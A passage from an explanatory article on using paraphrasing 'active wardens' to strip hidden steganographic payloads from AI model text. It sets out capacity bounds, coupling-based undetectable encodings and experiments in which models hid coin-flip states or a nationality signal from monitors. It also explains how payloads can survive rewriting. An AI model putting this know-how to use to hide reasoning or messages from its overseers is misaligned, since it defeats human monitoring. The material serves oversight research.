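# Active wardens in AI oversight: rewriting what a capable model reads or writes

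## What is an active warden, and what would one do in AI oversight?

An active warden is an overseer that alters the messages passing through it so that any content hidden in them no longer works. The term comes from research on steganography, which means hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that nobody suspects it exists. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message that everybody can see is there. Steganography now matters for AI oversight because language models (the programs behind chatbots) produce a great deal of text that other models read and act on, and overseers want to know that this text carries only what it appears to carry. An overseer can try to spot hidden content, but spotting it matters less if the overseer also rewrites the text.

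### The prisoners' problem

The cryptographer Gustavus Simmons introduced the standard model of hidden communication in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape but can communicate only through letters that the warden, Willie, inspects. If Willie catches them using a cipher, he will put them both in solitary confinement, so they need to hide the plan in letters that look harmless.

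According to *On The Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998), Simmons used the prison story to disguise a classified problem that he wanted academics to work on. The United States and the Soviet Union hoped to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would transmit, for example, the number of missiles but not their location. Someone had to work out how one side's equipment might hide prohibited information in the permitted data. This case is closer to AI oversight than the prison is, because the host country could not simply block the readings, which the treaty depended on.

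The innocent-looking letter is the cover, a term for any file or text that may carry hidden content. The payload is the hidden content that the sender wants the receiver to get. The key is secret knowledge, shared by the two, that lets the receiver extract the payload. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that "can" stands for 0 and "is able to" stands for 1. A letter with eight places where either wording would do can carry eight bits, enough for one typed character. The key is knowing which places count and which wording means which. The capacity is the number of payload bits that can reliably reach the receiver per message, here at most eight. Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1999), in *Information Hiding*, borrow Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 rule for ciphers, which is to assume that the opponent knows the method and to rely only on the key for security.

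Willie is a passive warden if he only reads the letters and raises an alarm when he finds something. An active warden changes the letters in transit to destroy any payload, detected or not, so he doesn't need to decide whether a given message is suspect. If Willie replaces every "is able to" with "can" in every letter that leaves the prison, he destroys Alice's payload and makes a harmless edit to everyone else's mail, without learning which letters carried a payload.

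Some writers also call an opponent active if he forges messages. In 1586, after breaking the cipher of Mary Queen of Scots, the English secret police added a postscript to one of her letters asking for the names of six conspirators. Simmons's own warden also hoped to deceive the prisoners with false messages. In later steganography research, the active warden's job is to alter messages to remove hidden content.

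### What the censor did to the telegram

Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives wartime postal censors as its example of an active warden. They deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, shifted the hands of watches, and replaced loose stamps and blank paper. According to *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, censors in many cases struck out innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random. Censors needed no evidence against a particular letter to make these changes.

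The best-known story concerns a cable that read "father is dead". The censor changed it to "father is deceased" and let it go. Back came the question "is father dead or deceased?" (Anderson puts the episode in the Second World War; the survey he later wrote with Petitcolas and Kuhn puts it in the First.)

The censor did not have to know the code, or even that there was one. He replaced a word with its synonym, reasoning that news of a real death would survive the change and a code word might not. This is paraphrasing, or rewording a text while keeping its meaning. But the receiver noticed the change, because two words that would mean the same thing to a grieving relative evidently had different meanings in the code. The censor was lucky that the reply revealed this. A more careful correspondent would have found an innocent reason to ask for the message again, and the censor could not have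 known whether his edit had broken a code or only reworded a condolence.

### Two different ways of winning

A passive warden wins by telling messages with payloads from clean ones. Hopper and colleagues turn this into a guessing game. The warden faces a source that produces either ordinary covers or covers with payloads inside. He knows the method, knows what normal traffic looks like, and may even choose the payloads; he lacks only the key. His score, which they call his advantage, is

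|Pr(he answers "hidden" when there is a payload) − Pr(he answers "hidden" when there is none)|.

The second term is the false-positive rate, the share of clean messages that the warden wrongly flags. A warden who flags every message catches every payload but scores zero, because both terms equal one. If no warden with realistic computing power can score appreciably above zero, the scheme is secure against passive wardens.

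For the active warden the same authors define a different contest. Alice hides the payload *m* in a message, the warden passes on an altered version *s′*, and Bob applies the key *K*. The warden's success is

Pr(Decode(*K*, *s′*) ≠ *m*),

the probability that Bob recovers something other than what Alice sent. Clean messages do not appear in the formula, because the warden never has to recognise one. In their place comes a restriction on how far *s′* may depart from the original. Without it, as Hopper and colleagues point out, the warden could replace every message with a fresh and unrelated one, and nothing of Alice's would arrive, including whatever she was entitled to say. Anderson and Petitcolas treat the restriction as a matter of prisoners' rights: a warden who mangles the mail without hard evidence has wronged the people writing it. For an AI system the restriction comes from the work,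 since the rewritten text must still be good for something, and how much of a payload can survive inside that restriction depends on what the rewrite has to preserve.

When a record company hides a copyright mark in a recording, pirates gain nothing by merely detecting it. They have to make it useless, either by removing it or by adding so many other marks that a court cannot tell which one is genuine. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that an attacker can disable an audio mark without locating it. They deleted a small proportion of the sound samples at random and duplicated a similar number of others. This shifted the recording by a few tens of microseconds, so a typical marking scheme could no longer find the samples where it had put the mark. In classical music, they could alter one sample in 500 this way before they or their laboratory colleagues heard any difference.

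Conversely, a payload can be hard to detect but easy to break. Some programs use a key to choose pixels in an image and store the payload in the least significant bit of each, where the eye will not see it. Almost any simple filter changes many of those bits. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, apply this distinction to text from language models. Several constructions come with proofs that, under stated assumptions, an observer cannot distinguish the output from normal writing. Those proofs do not establish whether the payload would survive a rewrite, which requires separate evidence.

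### The roles in an AI system

The parts in Simmons's story have fairly direct counterparts among models.

| Role | In the prison | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Alice | A model that writes text, or whoever produced the material that a model reads |
| Receiver | Bob | The model that reads the message after the rewriter |
| Cover | The letter | An answer, a reasoning text, a web page, a file, a training example |
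| Key | The agreed code | A shared codebook or random seed, or associations that the models acquired in training |
| Passive warden | Willie reading | The monitor: a program or model that reads messages and raises an alarm |
| Active warden | Willie editing | The rewriter: a program or model that changes messages in transit |

In the classical theory, Willie knows what innocent letters look like and judges a suspect letter against them. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison is circular for the reasoning of language models, because collecting innocent examples requires already knowing which reasoning is innocent, which is what the monitor is supposed to find out. Normal reasoning also differs so much between models that examples from one may be a poor guide to another. A rewriter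 doesn't need such examples, but it does need some idea of what the text is for in order to decide what to keep.

A rewriter can sanitise text or paraphrase it, and the set-up that Dimgba and Williams built does both. Sanitising means removing or normalising parts of an input that the task does not need. In one of their hiding schemes, the sender inserts invisible characters just before the final punctuation mark, one kind for 0 and another for 1. A short program deletes every invisible formatting character and leaves the visible text unchanged. In another scheme, the payload lies in the choice between synonyms, much like the choice between "can" and "is able to". Deleting invisible characters would leave this payload intact, so a small language model paraphrases the whole response, under instructions to change the wording and syntax but keep the meaning, facts, constraints and useful detail.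 The defender sees only the user's prompt and the response, never the payload or the codebook.

Dimgba and Williams cite network wardens in computer security as the established example of this idea. These wardens normalise the data packets that cross a network, so that fewer features of a packet can carry a covert signal. An operator can also combine monitoring with rewriting, so that the rewriter changes only what the monitor has flagged. This leaves most clean messages unchanged, but it also lets through intact any payload that the monitor misses.

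### Three places for a rewriter

An active warden can rewrite outside material before a model reads it. For example, an assistant might read a supplier's web page to compare prices, and the page might contain a line of invisible characters that the assistant may take as an instruction. A rewriter placed in front of the assistant strips those characters, restates the rest of the page in plain prose, and passes on only the restatement. The sender is a stranger, and the assistant needs no prior agreement or secret key to receive the hidden message, only the ability to read something that the human overseer cannot.

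An active warden can sit between two models, or between one model's reasoning and its answer. Dimgba and Williams place their defence between a model that writes a response and a cooperating receiver that tries to extract the payload from it. Within a single model, the warden would rewrite the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to track a sequence of coin flips while writing "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, so a reader without the codebook sees talk of the sky. If a warden paraphrased that chain of thought before the model answered, and the paraphrase lost those two words, the model would lose its record of the coin.

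Developers often train one model on text that another has written, and a rewriter can reword each example before the new model learns from it. Anwar and colleagues describe a test of this kind by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The testers collect reasoning texts from a trained model and have a second model paraphrase them. They then train one copy of the trained model's original base model on the original texts and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, they take the gap as evidence that the wording carried something beyond its plain meaning. This test uses the rewriter for measurement, whereas a protective rewriter would stay in place permanently. The results are hard to interpret. The paraphraser may drop honest steps of the reasoning and so create a gap where nothing was hidden, or it may leave a code intact and show no gap where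 something was. The base model may also fail to learn a code that the source model could use.

### Where the analogy is loose

Willie could defeat Alice and Bob by keeping them apart, because they are two people. When a model reasons, the sender and the receiver are the same model, and Anwar and colleagues treat the chain of thought as a message that the model writes to itself. The model doesn't need to agree on a key in secret beforehand, because whatever associations let it write the code also let it read the code. Kerckhoffs's distinction between a public method and a secret key is also less clear here, because a developer can have a complete copy of the model, including the key, without being able to say what the key is.

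Simmons's prisoners intend to deceive the warden, but a payload in model text may arise without any person or model intending it. A warden who finds a cipher has proof that the prisoners are deceiving him, while strange wording in a chain of thought proves very little because it may be a harmless by-product of training. OpenAI's o3 has produced reasoning with odd word choices of this kind, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether they are benign or an attempt at encoding.

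It can also be unclear whether a signal is hidden at all. To study such a case, Anwar and colleagues planted a signal in summaries of loan applications. They used biased data in which English applicants were always refused a loan and Welsh applicants always got one. They trained a model to summarise each application, using a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants, and to decide from the summary alone. They penalised it for mentioning nationality outright. The model predicted the decisions with about 90 percent accuracy, while the legitimate rule of comparing income with expenses reaches only 70 percent.

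Whether this counts as steganography depends on who can read it. Anwar and colleagues measure that with the steganographic gap, which is how much access to a message improves task performance for a reader who knows the code, minus the improvement for a comparable reader who does not. On the loan summaries they found no positive gap, and so no steganography by this measure, because the untrained base model predicted the decision from the tone as often as the trained one did. A rewriter that flattened the tone would still have removed the signal, because it does not have to decide first whether anything is hidden.

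The last difference is that a warden in AI oversight is likely to be weaker than the models it oversees. Earlier writers worried about a warden who is too powerful. Anderson and Petitcolas, for example, imagine a pirate attacking a 1997 recording with the technology of 2047. An AI overseer wants a rewriter that it trusts and that is practical to run on every message, which favours small models. Dimgba and Williams used a model with two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to paraphrase text from models with seven billion. The receiver may be far more capable still, and may find meaning in patterns that the rewriter doesn't recognise and has no reason to change.

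## How much hidden information can survive a rewrite that keeps the meaning?

A sender can hide information in a message's wording or in its content. A rewriter that keeps the meaning can erase what is hidden in the wording, but it must pass on the content, along with anything hidden there. The number of hidden bits that survive therefore depends on how many different things the sender could plausibly have said and how many of those differences the rewriter must preserve. Most of the mathematics for this predates today's language models.

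### Payloads in the wording

Anderson and Petitcolas group messages with the same meaning or effect into equivalence classes. "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" and "On Tuesday the parcel will arrive" belong to one class. Willie can choose one message from each class and send it whenever Alice writes any message in that class, as he did when he replaced every "is able to" with "can". *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this method to the outgoing messages of AI agents, mapping synonyms, contractions and active or passive voice to one standard form. Willie can also choose a message from the class at random. *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models* (Perry, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) notes that fresh random choices erase the payload without changing the visible content.

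Equivalence classes also arise where nobody means to hide anything. A cartographer drawing a small map from a detailed one must choose which bends of a coastline to keep, and many choices would work equally well. Programmers can likewise save a processor's registers (its small internal stores) in different orders. IBM used this order as a "birthmark" in litigation against pirates who had copied its PC-AT computer's built-in software.

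Anderson and Petitcolas measure what these choices can carry with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. If a source produces outcome *x* with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

H = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

Eight equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

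They imagine Alice working under the cover of a news agency, where she has to report events more or less truthfully. *M* is the set of cover texts that the situation allows, and *E* is the set of encodings she may use for them. The covert capacity is then at most

H(*E*) − H(*M*).

H(*E*) is the uncertainty about the exact text that goes out, and H(*M*) is the uncertainty about the news it reports. H(*M*) is subtracted because Alice doesn't choose the news. Suppose there are four equally likely stories and 32 equally likely ways to write each one, which makes 128 possible texts. H(*E*) is then 7 bits and H(*M*) is 2 bits, so Alice can hide at most 5 bits. If Willie rewrites every version of a story as one standard text, only four texts remain, H(*E*) falls to 2 bits, and the bound falls to zero.

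The same bound can be stated in terms of file compression. A lossless compressor must be able to restore the exact text, while a lossy one may restore any equivalent text. The payload can be at most as large as the difference between the two compressed sizes. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2007) proves a formal version for a passive warden, in which the capacity is at most H(*S*) − R(*D*), where H(*S*) is the entropy of the cover and R(*D*) is the smallest number of bits that can describe it when the sender may distort it by an amount *D*.

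Anderson and Petitcolas warn that their figure is only an upper bound. Alice may be unable to use all 5 bits safely, because some of the 32 wordings may look odd to a monitor that knows how the agency normally writes. The assumption that events fix *M* is the more serious limitation for an overseer. If all four stories are true and Alice decides which one to report, her choice carries up to 2 more bits. Willie cannot remove them by rewording, because a faithful rewording still reports the story she chose.

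Wording and content may also be hard to separate. Anderson and Petitcolas expect Willie to be able to replace the redundant part of a message with noise if his model of the communication is as good as Alice and Bob's and the redundancy separates cleanly from the content. They describe a contest in which a software author marks a program by swapping pieces of code for equivalent pieces, and a pirate does the same to remove the marks. A pirate who knows every equivalence the author used may be able to block the channel completely. If the author knows more equivalences than the pirate, some marks will survive.

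### A warden who may change only a little

Willie often can't separate the payload from the content in pictures and sound, so he has to damage the cover a little to damage the payload. He can add as much noise as Alice can without spoiling a picture, but he doesn't know where hers is. Anderson and Petitcolas work out an example in which Alice and Willie may each change at most one bit in every *k*.

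Alice uses a key to sort the cover's bits into groups of *k*. Each group carries one payload bit as its parity, which is whether the group contains an odd or an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit in a group changes the parity, so she can flip whichever one is least noticeable. Larger groups also disguise the payload better from a passive warden, because their parities are closer to random. If 60 percent of the cover's bits are 1s, a single bit takes its more common value with probability 0.6, the parity of two bits with probability 0.52, and the parity of three with probability 0.504.

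If Willie knew the groups, he could flip one bit in each and reverse the whole payload. Without the key, he can only scatter his changes. Any given bit escapes with probability 1 − 1/*k*, so a whole group escapes with probability of about

(1 − 1/*k*)^*k*.

Willie, the warden, made one change per group on average, but some groups received two or three and more than a third received none. The chance that a group receives no change is 0.35 for groups of ten and 0.37 for groups of a hundred, and it approaches 1/*e*, or about 0.368, as the groups grow.

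Far less than a third of the payload gets through, however, because Bob cannot tell which groups Willie left unchanged. He reads the right bit about 57 percent of the time, including the groups where two changes cancelled out, compared with 50 percent if he guessed. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, each group then carries about 0.013 bits. A cover of one million bits, in groups of 100, could carry 10,000 payload bits without Willie. After his changes it can carry about 127, provided that Alice uses a very good error-correcting code (redundancy that lets the receiver repair damage). Willie has removed almost 99 percent of the capacity, but the remaining bits are still about the length of an ordinary encryption key.

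Larger groups hide Alice's message better from a monitor, but an active warden is more likely to alter a bit in each one. If Willie still changes one bit in 100 and Alice moves to groups of 300, only about 5 percent of the groups get through unchanged.

A paraphraser may replace every word of a text, so it has no such limit on how much it can change. It is limited instead in which texts it may substitute for the original, and analyzing that limit requires different theory.

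### Which messages may replace which

Hopper and colleagues describe the restriction on the warden with a relation *R*, a list of permitted replacements. If Alice sends *x*, Willie may pass on *y* only if the pair (*x*, *y*) is in *R*. The list could express a rule such as "change at most 10 percent of the bits" or, for text, "keep the meaning". Let *D* be the probability distribution of the messages that Alice might ordinarily send at this point in the conversation. They then define

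I(*R*, *D*) = max over *y* of Σ Pr(*x*), summed over all *x* with (*x*, *y*) in *R*.

I(*R*, *D*) is found by adding up, for each possible replacement *y*, the probabilities of all the originals that Willie may turn into *y*, and then taking the largest total. If that total is 1, Willie may substitute a single message for anything Alice is likely to send. He sends it every time, and Bob learns nothing. Robust hiding therefore requires I(*R*, *D*) to be at most some number δ below 1. This must hold after every possible conversation history, because Hopper and colleagues let Willie steer the conversation to the point that suits him best.

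They prove that the condition is also sufficient. Their construction is easiest to follow for a one-bit payload. Suppose Alice and Bob secretly share two ordinary messages, drawn independently from *D*, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. Alice sends the one she needs, and Willie replaces it with *y*. Bob checks which of the two messages Willie could have turned into *y*. The message Alice sent always passes, since Willie obeys the rules, so Bob is in doubt only if the other one passes too. Willie has never seen the other message, so the probability that it passes is at most δ.

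Alice repeats the procedure with *n* fresh pairs, and the probability that Bob remains in doubt falls to at most δ^*n*. With δ = 1/2, twenty messages bring it below one in a million. Even with δ = 0.9, when some replacement is acceptable for up to 90 percent of what Alice might say, 132 messages are enough. A monitor sees nothing unusual, because everything Alice sends is an ordinary sample of what she would have sent anyway.

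Alice and Bob don't have to exchange the message pairs in advance. Both run the same program for generating ordinary messages and feed it pseudorandom numbers computed from their shared key and a counter. Bob can then regenerate both the message Alice would send for 0 and the one she would send for 1.

To send more, Alice lets a series of *ℓ* messages stand for one of 2^*b* possible payloads, and Bob regenerates all 2^*b* candidate series. A wrong candidate fits what he received with probability at most δ^*ℓ*, so the expected number of wrong matches is below 2^*b* × δ^*ℓ*. This stays small as long as *b* is somewhat less than *ℓ* log₂(1/δ). The rate that Alice can rely on is therefore about

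log₂(1/δ) bits per message.

The time Bob needs to check every candidate grows exponentially with the length of the series. Hopper and colleagues also give a faster method that cuts the payload into short blocks, adds redundancy at the end, and comes close to the same rate.

A matching upper bound has also been proved, but only for the worst case. For every δ between 0 and 1, there is some source of messages and some relation *R* for which any attempt to send noticeably more than log₂(1/δ) bits per message almost always fails once the series is long. The example is a source of random bit strings in which Willie may flip a limited number of bits. So no all-purpose scheme can promise a higher rate, though more may still get through for a particular source and rewriter.

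The assumptions are strong. Alice and Bob share a key and a synchronised counter. Alice, Bob and Willie all have a program that samples ordinary messages and gives the same output whenever it receives the same random numbers. Alice and Bob know the rules Willie must follow, or at least a looser version of them. Willie replaces messages one for one and never drops or reorders them. Hopper and colleagues call the construction "most likely impractical", and a person writing letters could not repeat the process with the same random numbers. The shared sampler is a more natural assumption for language models, since two copies of a model with the same prompt and random seed can in principle produce the same text.

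*R* is harder to determine. *Achieving Efficient and Provably Secure Steganography in Practice* (2017) objects that the practical relevance of these limits on the warden is unclear. The objection is reasonable for English prose, because nobody has a list of which paragraphs may replace which. The numbers are easier to determine when the permitted contents form a short list.

### An example with solution methods

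Suppose a mathematics problem has eight well-known solution methods, and a model would ordinarily use each with probability 1/8. The model writes out one solution. A rewriter then changes the notation, wording and layout, but has to keep the method, perhaps because a student wants to learn from it.

If a rewritten solution *y* uses induction, only solutions by induction could have become *y*, and their total probability is 1/8. The same holds for the other seven methods, so δ = 1/8 and log₂(1/δ) = 3 bits. The sender can convey all 3 bits in a single message with no risk of error. The key assigns a three-bit label to each method, the sender uses the method whose label matches the payload, and the receiver recognises the method in the rewritten text. If the payload looks random, as an encrypted one does, all eight methods turn up equally often, so a monitor that knows the normal frequencies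 detects no deviation from them.

If the rewriter may substitute any correct solution, it can send the same textbook proof whatever it receives. That proof can replace every original, so δ = 1 and no bits survive. In an intermediate case, four of the methods are algebraic and four are geometric, and the rewriter only has to preserve which family the method belongs to. Then δ = 1/2 and 1 bit survives.

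The permitted replacements can also overlap. For example, the eight methods could form a ring in which the rewriter either keeps the original method or switches to one of its two neighbours. Each received method then has three possible originals, so δ = 3/8 and log₂(1/δ) is about 1.4 bits. If the rewriter picks among the three at random, the capacity is exactly log₂(1/δ), so the worst-case bound is the true limit in this case.

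With unequal probabilities the guarantee and the entropy come apart. Suppose there are four methods, which the model ordinarily uses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the rewriter must keep the method. The largest total is now 1/2, which belongs to the commonest method, so the guarantee is log₂ 2 = 1 bit per message. The entropy is higher:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

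A sender can reach the higher figure by letting the next bits of the payload select the method. The bit 0 selects the first method, 10 the second, 110 the third and 111 the fourth. If the payload consists of random bits, the sender uses the first method half the time, the second a quarter of the time, and the third and fourth an eighth of the time each, which matches their natural frequencies. The sender transmits an average of 1.75 bits per message, and all of them survive the rewrite.

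| What the rewriter must keep | δ | Guaranteed rate, log₂(1/δ) | Entropy of what it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method, out of eight equally likely ones | 1/8 | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| The family, out of two equally likely ones | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Only correctness | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| The method, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 bit | 1.75 bits |

An overseer who wants to cap the leak should use the entropy, which is safer than the guaranteed rate because a sender may exceed that rate. The entropy limit holds only if a monitor would notice the model departing from its usual habits. If nobody tracks how often the model uses each method, the sender can use all four equally often and send 2 bits.

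Tasks with one obvious solution can carry much less hidden information. If a model uses the standard method 99 percent of the time and a single alternative otherwise, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so sending one hidden bit takes about twelve messages. Long answers can carry more because independent choices add up. An answer with ten separate four-way choices that the rewriter must preserve, such as which example to give or which step to prove first, can carry 20 bits if the options are equally likely. Small amounts also add up across messages, so at 3 bits each, 43 solutions are enough to pass on a 128-bit key.

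Moving the payload from words to meanings protects it from rewording, but the sender pays for this in capacity. Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, model the situation as a game. The hider moves first and chooses how to alter the meaning of a cover, within limits. The attacker then sees only the transmitted symbols and changes them, also within limits, and the receiver decodes from the meanings alone. The capacity is the best result that the hider can secure against the attacker's best reply:

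max over hiding strategies *Q*, min over attacks *A*, of I(*U*; *Y* | *K*) − I(*U*; *S* | *K*).

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. *U* is a helper variable that the hider uses to build the code, *Y* is the meaning that arrives, *S* is the meaning of the original cover and *K* is the shared side information. The hider can send more when *Y* reveals more about *U*, but less when *U* has to be fitted to a cover that already has a meaning. Huo and Xiang find that, under comparable limits, the capacity of semantic hiding never exceeds that of ordinary hiding. In their numerical examples, semantic capacity falls as they merge symbols into broader classes of meaning.

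### Payloads in plain sight

A payload need not be hidden from the warden if it is in content that the warden must preserve. Craver (1998), in *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden*, introduced the supraliminal channel, in which the warden can read the information but cannot modify it. For example, a short message might determine the subject of a photograph, and the subject stays the same however much noise the warden adds.

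Anderson and Petitcolas suggest hiding information in the sequence of places that a short story mentions. An author can tie the features of real towns so closely to the plot that a censor could not change the towns without rewriting the whole story. If each place comes from an agreed list of 64 towns, it carries 6 bits, so a story that visits eight carries 48. Willie, the warden, can look up the same list and read the bits. He learns nothing from them as long as they look random, because an innocent story would also give him random-looking bits.

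Craver wanted to let Alice and Bob communicate without having agreed on a key before their arrest. In a variant that Anderson and Petitcolas describe, Alice uses a short one-time key to hide a long message in the fine detail of a cover. Once Bob has the cover, she sends the key in content that Willie cannot alter. By then, Willie can no longer use the key to target his changes.

Supraliminal channels are usually narrow, and many carry too little data for anything beyond exchanging keys (Crawford and Aycock, 2009, *Supraliminal Audio Steganography*). *A supraliminal channel in a videoconferencing application* (Craver, Li and colleagues, 2008) describes a wider one in Apple's iChat, which let users replace the background of their video with an animation. Random numbers drove some of the animations. The researchers replaced those numbers with encrypted text, so that, for example, the positions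 of falling raindrops carried the payload, and the receiver worked out the numbers from the picture. The channel could carry hundreds of bits per second, and light noise did not remove the data because the raindrops were clearly visible parts of the scene.

Von Ahn and Hopper object in *Public Key Steganography* that Craver assumes both a function that reads bits from a cover's unalterable content and a way to produce a suitable cover for any chosen bits. They regard his security arguments as heuristic. In 2008 Craver and his co-authors still considered it difficult to generate innocent-looking content automatically. Language models have made this much easier, since they can write a plausible story around any eight towns. But a given rewriter may not leave the towns alone. It could move a story elsewhere if nobody has told it to keep the setting, though it has less freedom to change the places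 in a travel itinerary, because they are the main content.

### Hiding without a shared key

When the sender and receiver share no key, the warden can disrupt the hidden channel with very few changes. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, prove that the number of errors needed grows no faster than the square root of the cover's length. A cover 100 times longer withstands at most about ten times as many errors, so the warden has to damage a smaller share of it. Spreading a message over a larger cover therefore makes it less robust, contrary to intuition. The law holds even for a single message of fixed length, and even if the warden has to place the errors at random.

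This is because a public code must look random. Willie can read whatever Bob can read, so any visible pattern in the bits would give Alice away, including the patterns that error-correcting codes create. Suppose she sends one bit through a series of 10,000 coin flips, where more heads than tails means 1. The series has to pass for fair flips, so one side's lead will normally be small. On average, Willie has to turn over only about 40 coins, or 0.4 percent, to reverse the majority. With a million flips he needs about 400, or 0.04 percent.

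Craver, Li and Yu, in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state*, explain the general case by treating each possible transmission as a point in a space with *n* dimensions, one for each bit, and all the transmissions that decode to the same payload as a ball. For her transmission to look random, Alice must pick her point uniformly from the whole ball. In a ball of radius *r*, a random point lies on average *r*/(*n* + 1) from the surface, which is a third of the radius in two dimensions but about a thousandth in a thousand dimensions. Nearly every transmission is therefore close to the boundary with another payload, and a few well-chosen errors make it decode to that payload instead. Craver, Li and Yu calculated this effect for payloads of 10, 100 and 4,096 bits and found that most transmissions had one or two fragile bits, whatever the code.

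Willie has to keep damaging the messages, because Alice and Bob can keep trying to agree on a key. Craver, Li and Yu describe a protocol in which the two each send random-looking numbers every round, and any pair that arrives intact gives them a shared secret key that Willie cannot compute. If a number arrives undamaged with probability *P*, they need 1/*P*² rounds on average. If half the numbers are damaged, they need four rounds, or 2.29 if they also try combinations with the previous round's numbers. If only one number in a hundred gets through, they need 10,000. Their analysis requires truly random bits, and they left open whether Alice could do better with bits that no feasible test can distinguish from random ones.

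Li and Craver question whether supraliminal channels can exist, since even very robust channels become more vulnerable as the cover grows. Their doubt applies to content that the warden can occasionally alter. If a rewriter sometimes merges two steps of a proof or drops a town from a story, a long unkeyed payload is likely to fail. But if the rewriter never changes the solution method, the 3 bits encoded in the choice of method survive.

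A shared key solves this problem for Alice and Bob. Alice can add error correction to her message and then encrypt the result. Only Bob can then see the pattern, and Willie no longer knows which bits matter. An active warden can therefore stop strangers from agreeing on a key, but this may not help against two copies of the same model, because they may already share a key.

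## Can an overseer remove what it is too weak to detect?

The argument for letting a weak overseer rewrite a stronger model's messages depends on three premises: hidden content can be impossible to detect, removing it does not require detecting it, and a rewriter cannot pass on a code that it cannot read. Researchers have proved the first two under conditions that an AI system may or may not meet. The third is only partly true, because a rewriter can copy things it doesn't understand.

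### When no test can find the payload

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the passive warden's guessing game as a statistical test. Ordinary covers come from a probability distribution P_C, and messages with payloads come from another distribution, P_S. Cachin measures how far apart the two are with the relative entropy

D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(*x*) log₂ [P_C(*x*) / P_S(*x*)],

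summed over all possible messages *x*. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A scheme is perfectly secure if the relative entropy is zero.

Suppose that people who could write either "can" or "is able to" choose "can" three times out of four. Alice encodes random bits in this choice, so she uses each wording half the time. The relative entropy is then

3/4 × log₂(3/2) + 1/4 × log₂(1/2) ≈ 0.19 bits per choice.

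One choice gives Willie very little evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If he counts how often Alice writes "can" and accepts a 5 percent false-positive rate, he fails to detect her about a quarter of the time after 20 choices and about once in 5,000 after 100.

Cachin also shows that if the relative entropy is at most ε, a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner misses a payload with probability at least 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, he misses at least 93 percent of them. With perfect security, a warden can do no better than guess, however many messages he collects and however much computing power he has. Hopper and colleagues' definition of security is weaker because it covers only wardens with realistic computing power.

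Cachin warns that the definition is only as good as the model of ordinary covers. If ordinary covers were random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. This objection is much weaker when the sender is a language model, because the model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) at every step. Anyone running the model therefore has the exact distribution of its ordinary output.

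The sender then needs a rule for turning payloads into messages that leaves this distribution unchanged. According to *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024), Schroeder de Witt and colleagues proved in 2023 that a rule is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities whose row and column totals are two given distributions, here those of the payload and the message. For a random payload bit and the choice of wording above, one coupling is:

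| | "can" | "is able to" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Payload 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

To send 0, Alice always writes "can". To send 1, she tosses a coin between the two wordings. The bottom row matches ordinary usage, so the relative entropy is zero. If Bob reads "is able to", he knows that the bit is 1, and if he reads "can", 0 is twice as likely as 1. On average he gains 0.31 bits, compared with 1 bit under Alice's detectable scheme. Alice can send more by encoding two bits at a time. If three of the four possible payloads map to "can" and one maps to "is able to", the choice carries 0.81 bits, which is its full entropy. When Bob reads "can", he uses later choices in the text to work out which of the three payloads she meant.

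Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also proved which coupling gives the receiver the most information. The mutual information between payload *X* and message *Y* is

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − H(*X*, *Y*).

The table's totals fix the first two terms, so the best coupling is the one with the smallest joint entropy H(*X*, *Y*), called the minimum-entropy coupling. Finding it exactly is strongly NP-hard, as *Efficient ε-approximate minimum-entropy couplings* (2025) notes, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for every case. Using an approximation reduces the sender's capacity but not the security, because every coupling is perfectly secure.

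iMEC, a scheme that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues built on this theory, accumulates information over successive tokens until the receiver can determine the whole payload. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports that iMEC produces some bit errors and that the computation it needs grows as |*V*| log |*V*|, where |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, which makes it slow for a full vocabulary. In *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, Wang and Moulin construct perfectly secure codes that still carry hidden data at a positive rate as covers get longer, provided that the cover's symbols are independent and follow the same distribution.

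A more capable monitor that only reads the text does no better than a weak one against this kind of sender. But the payload is still in the exact choice of words, which a paraphraser changes.

### Filters that are cheaper than the model

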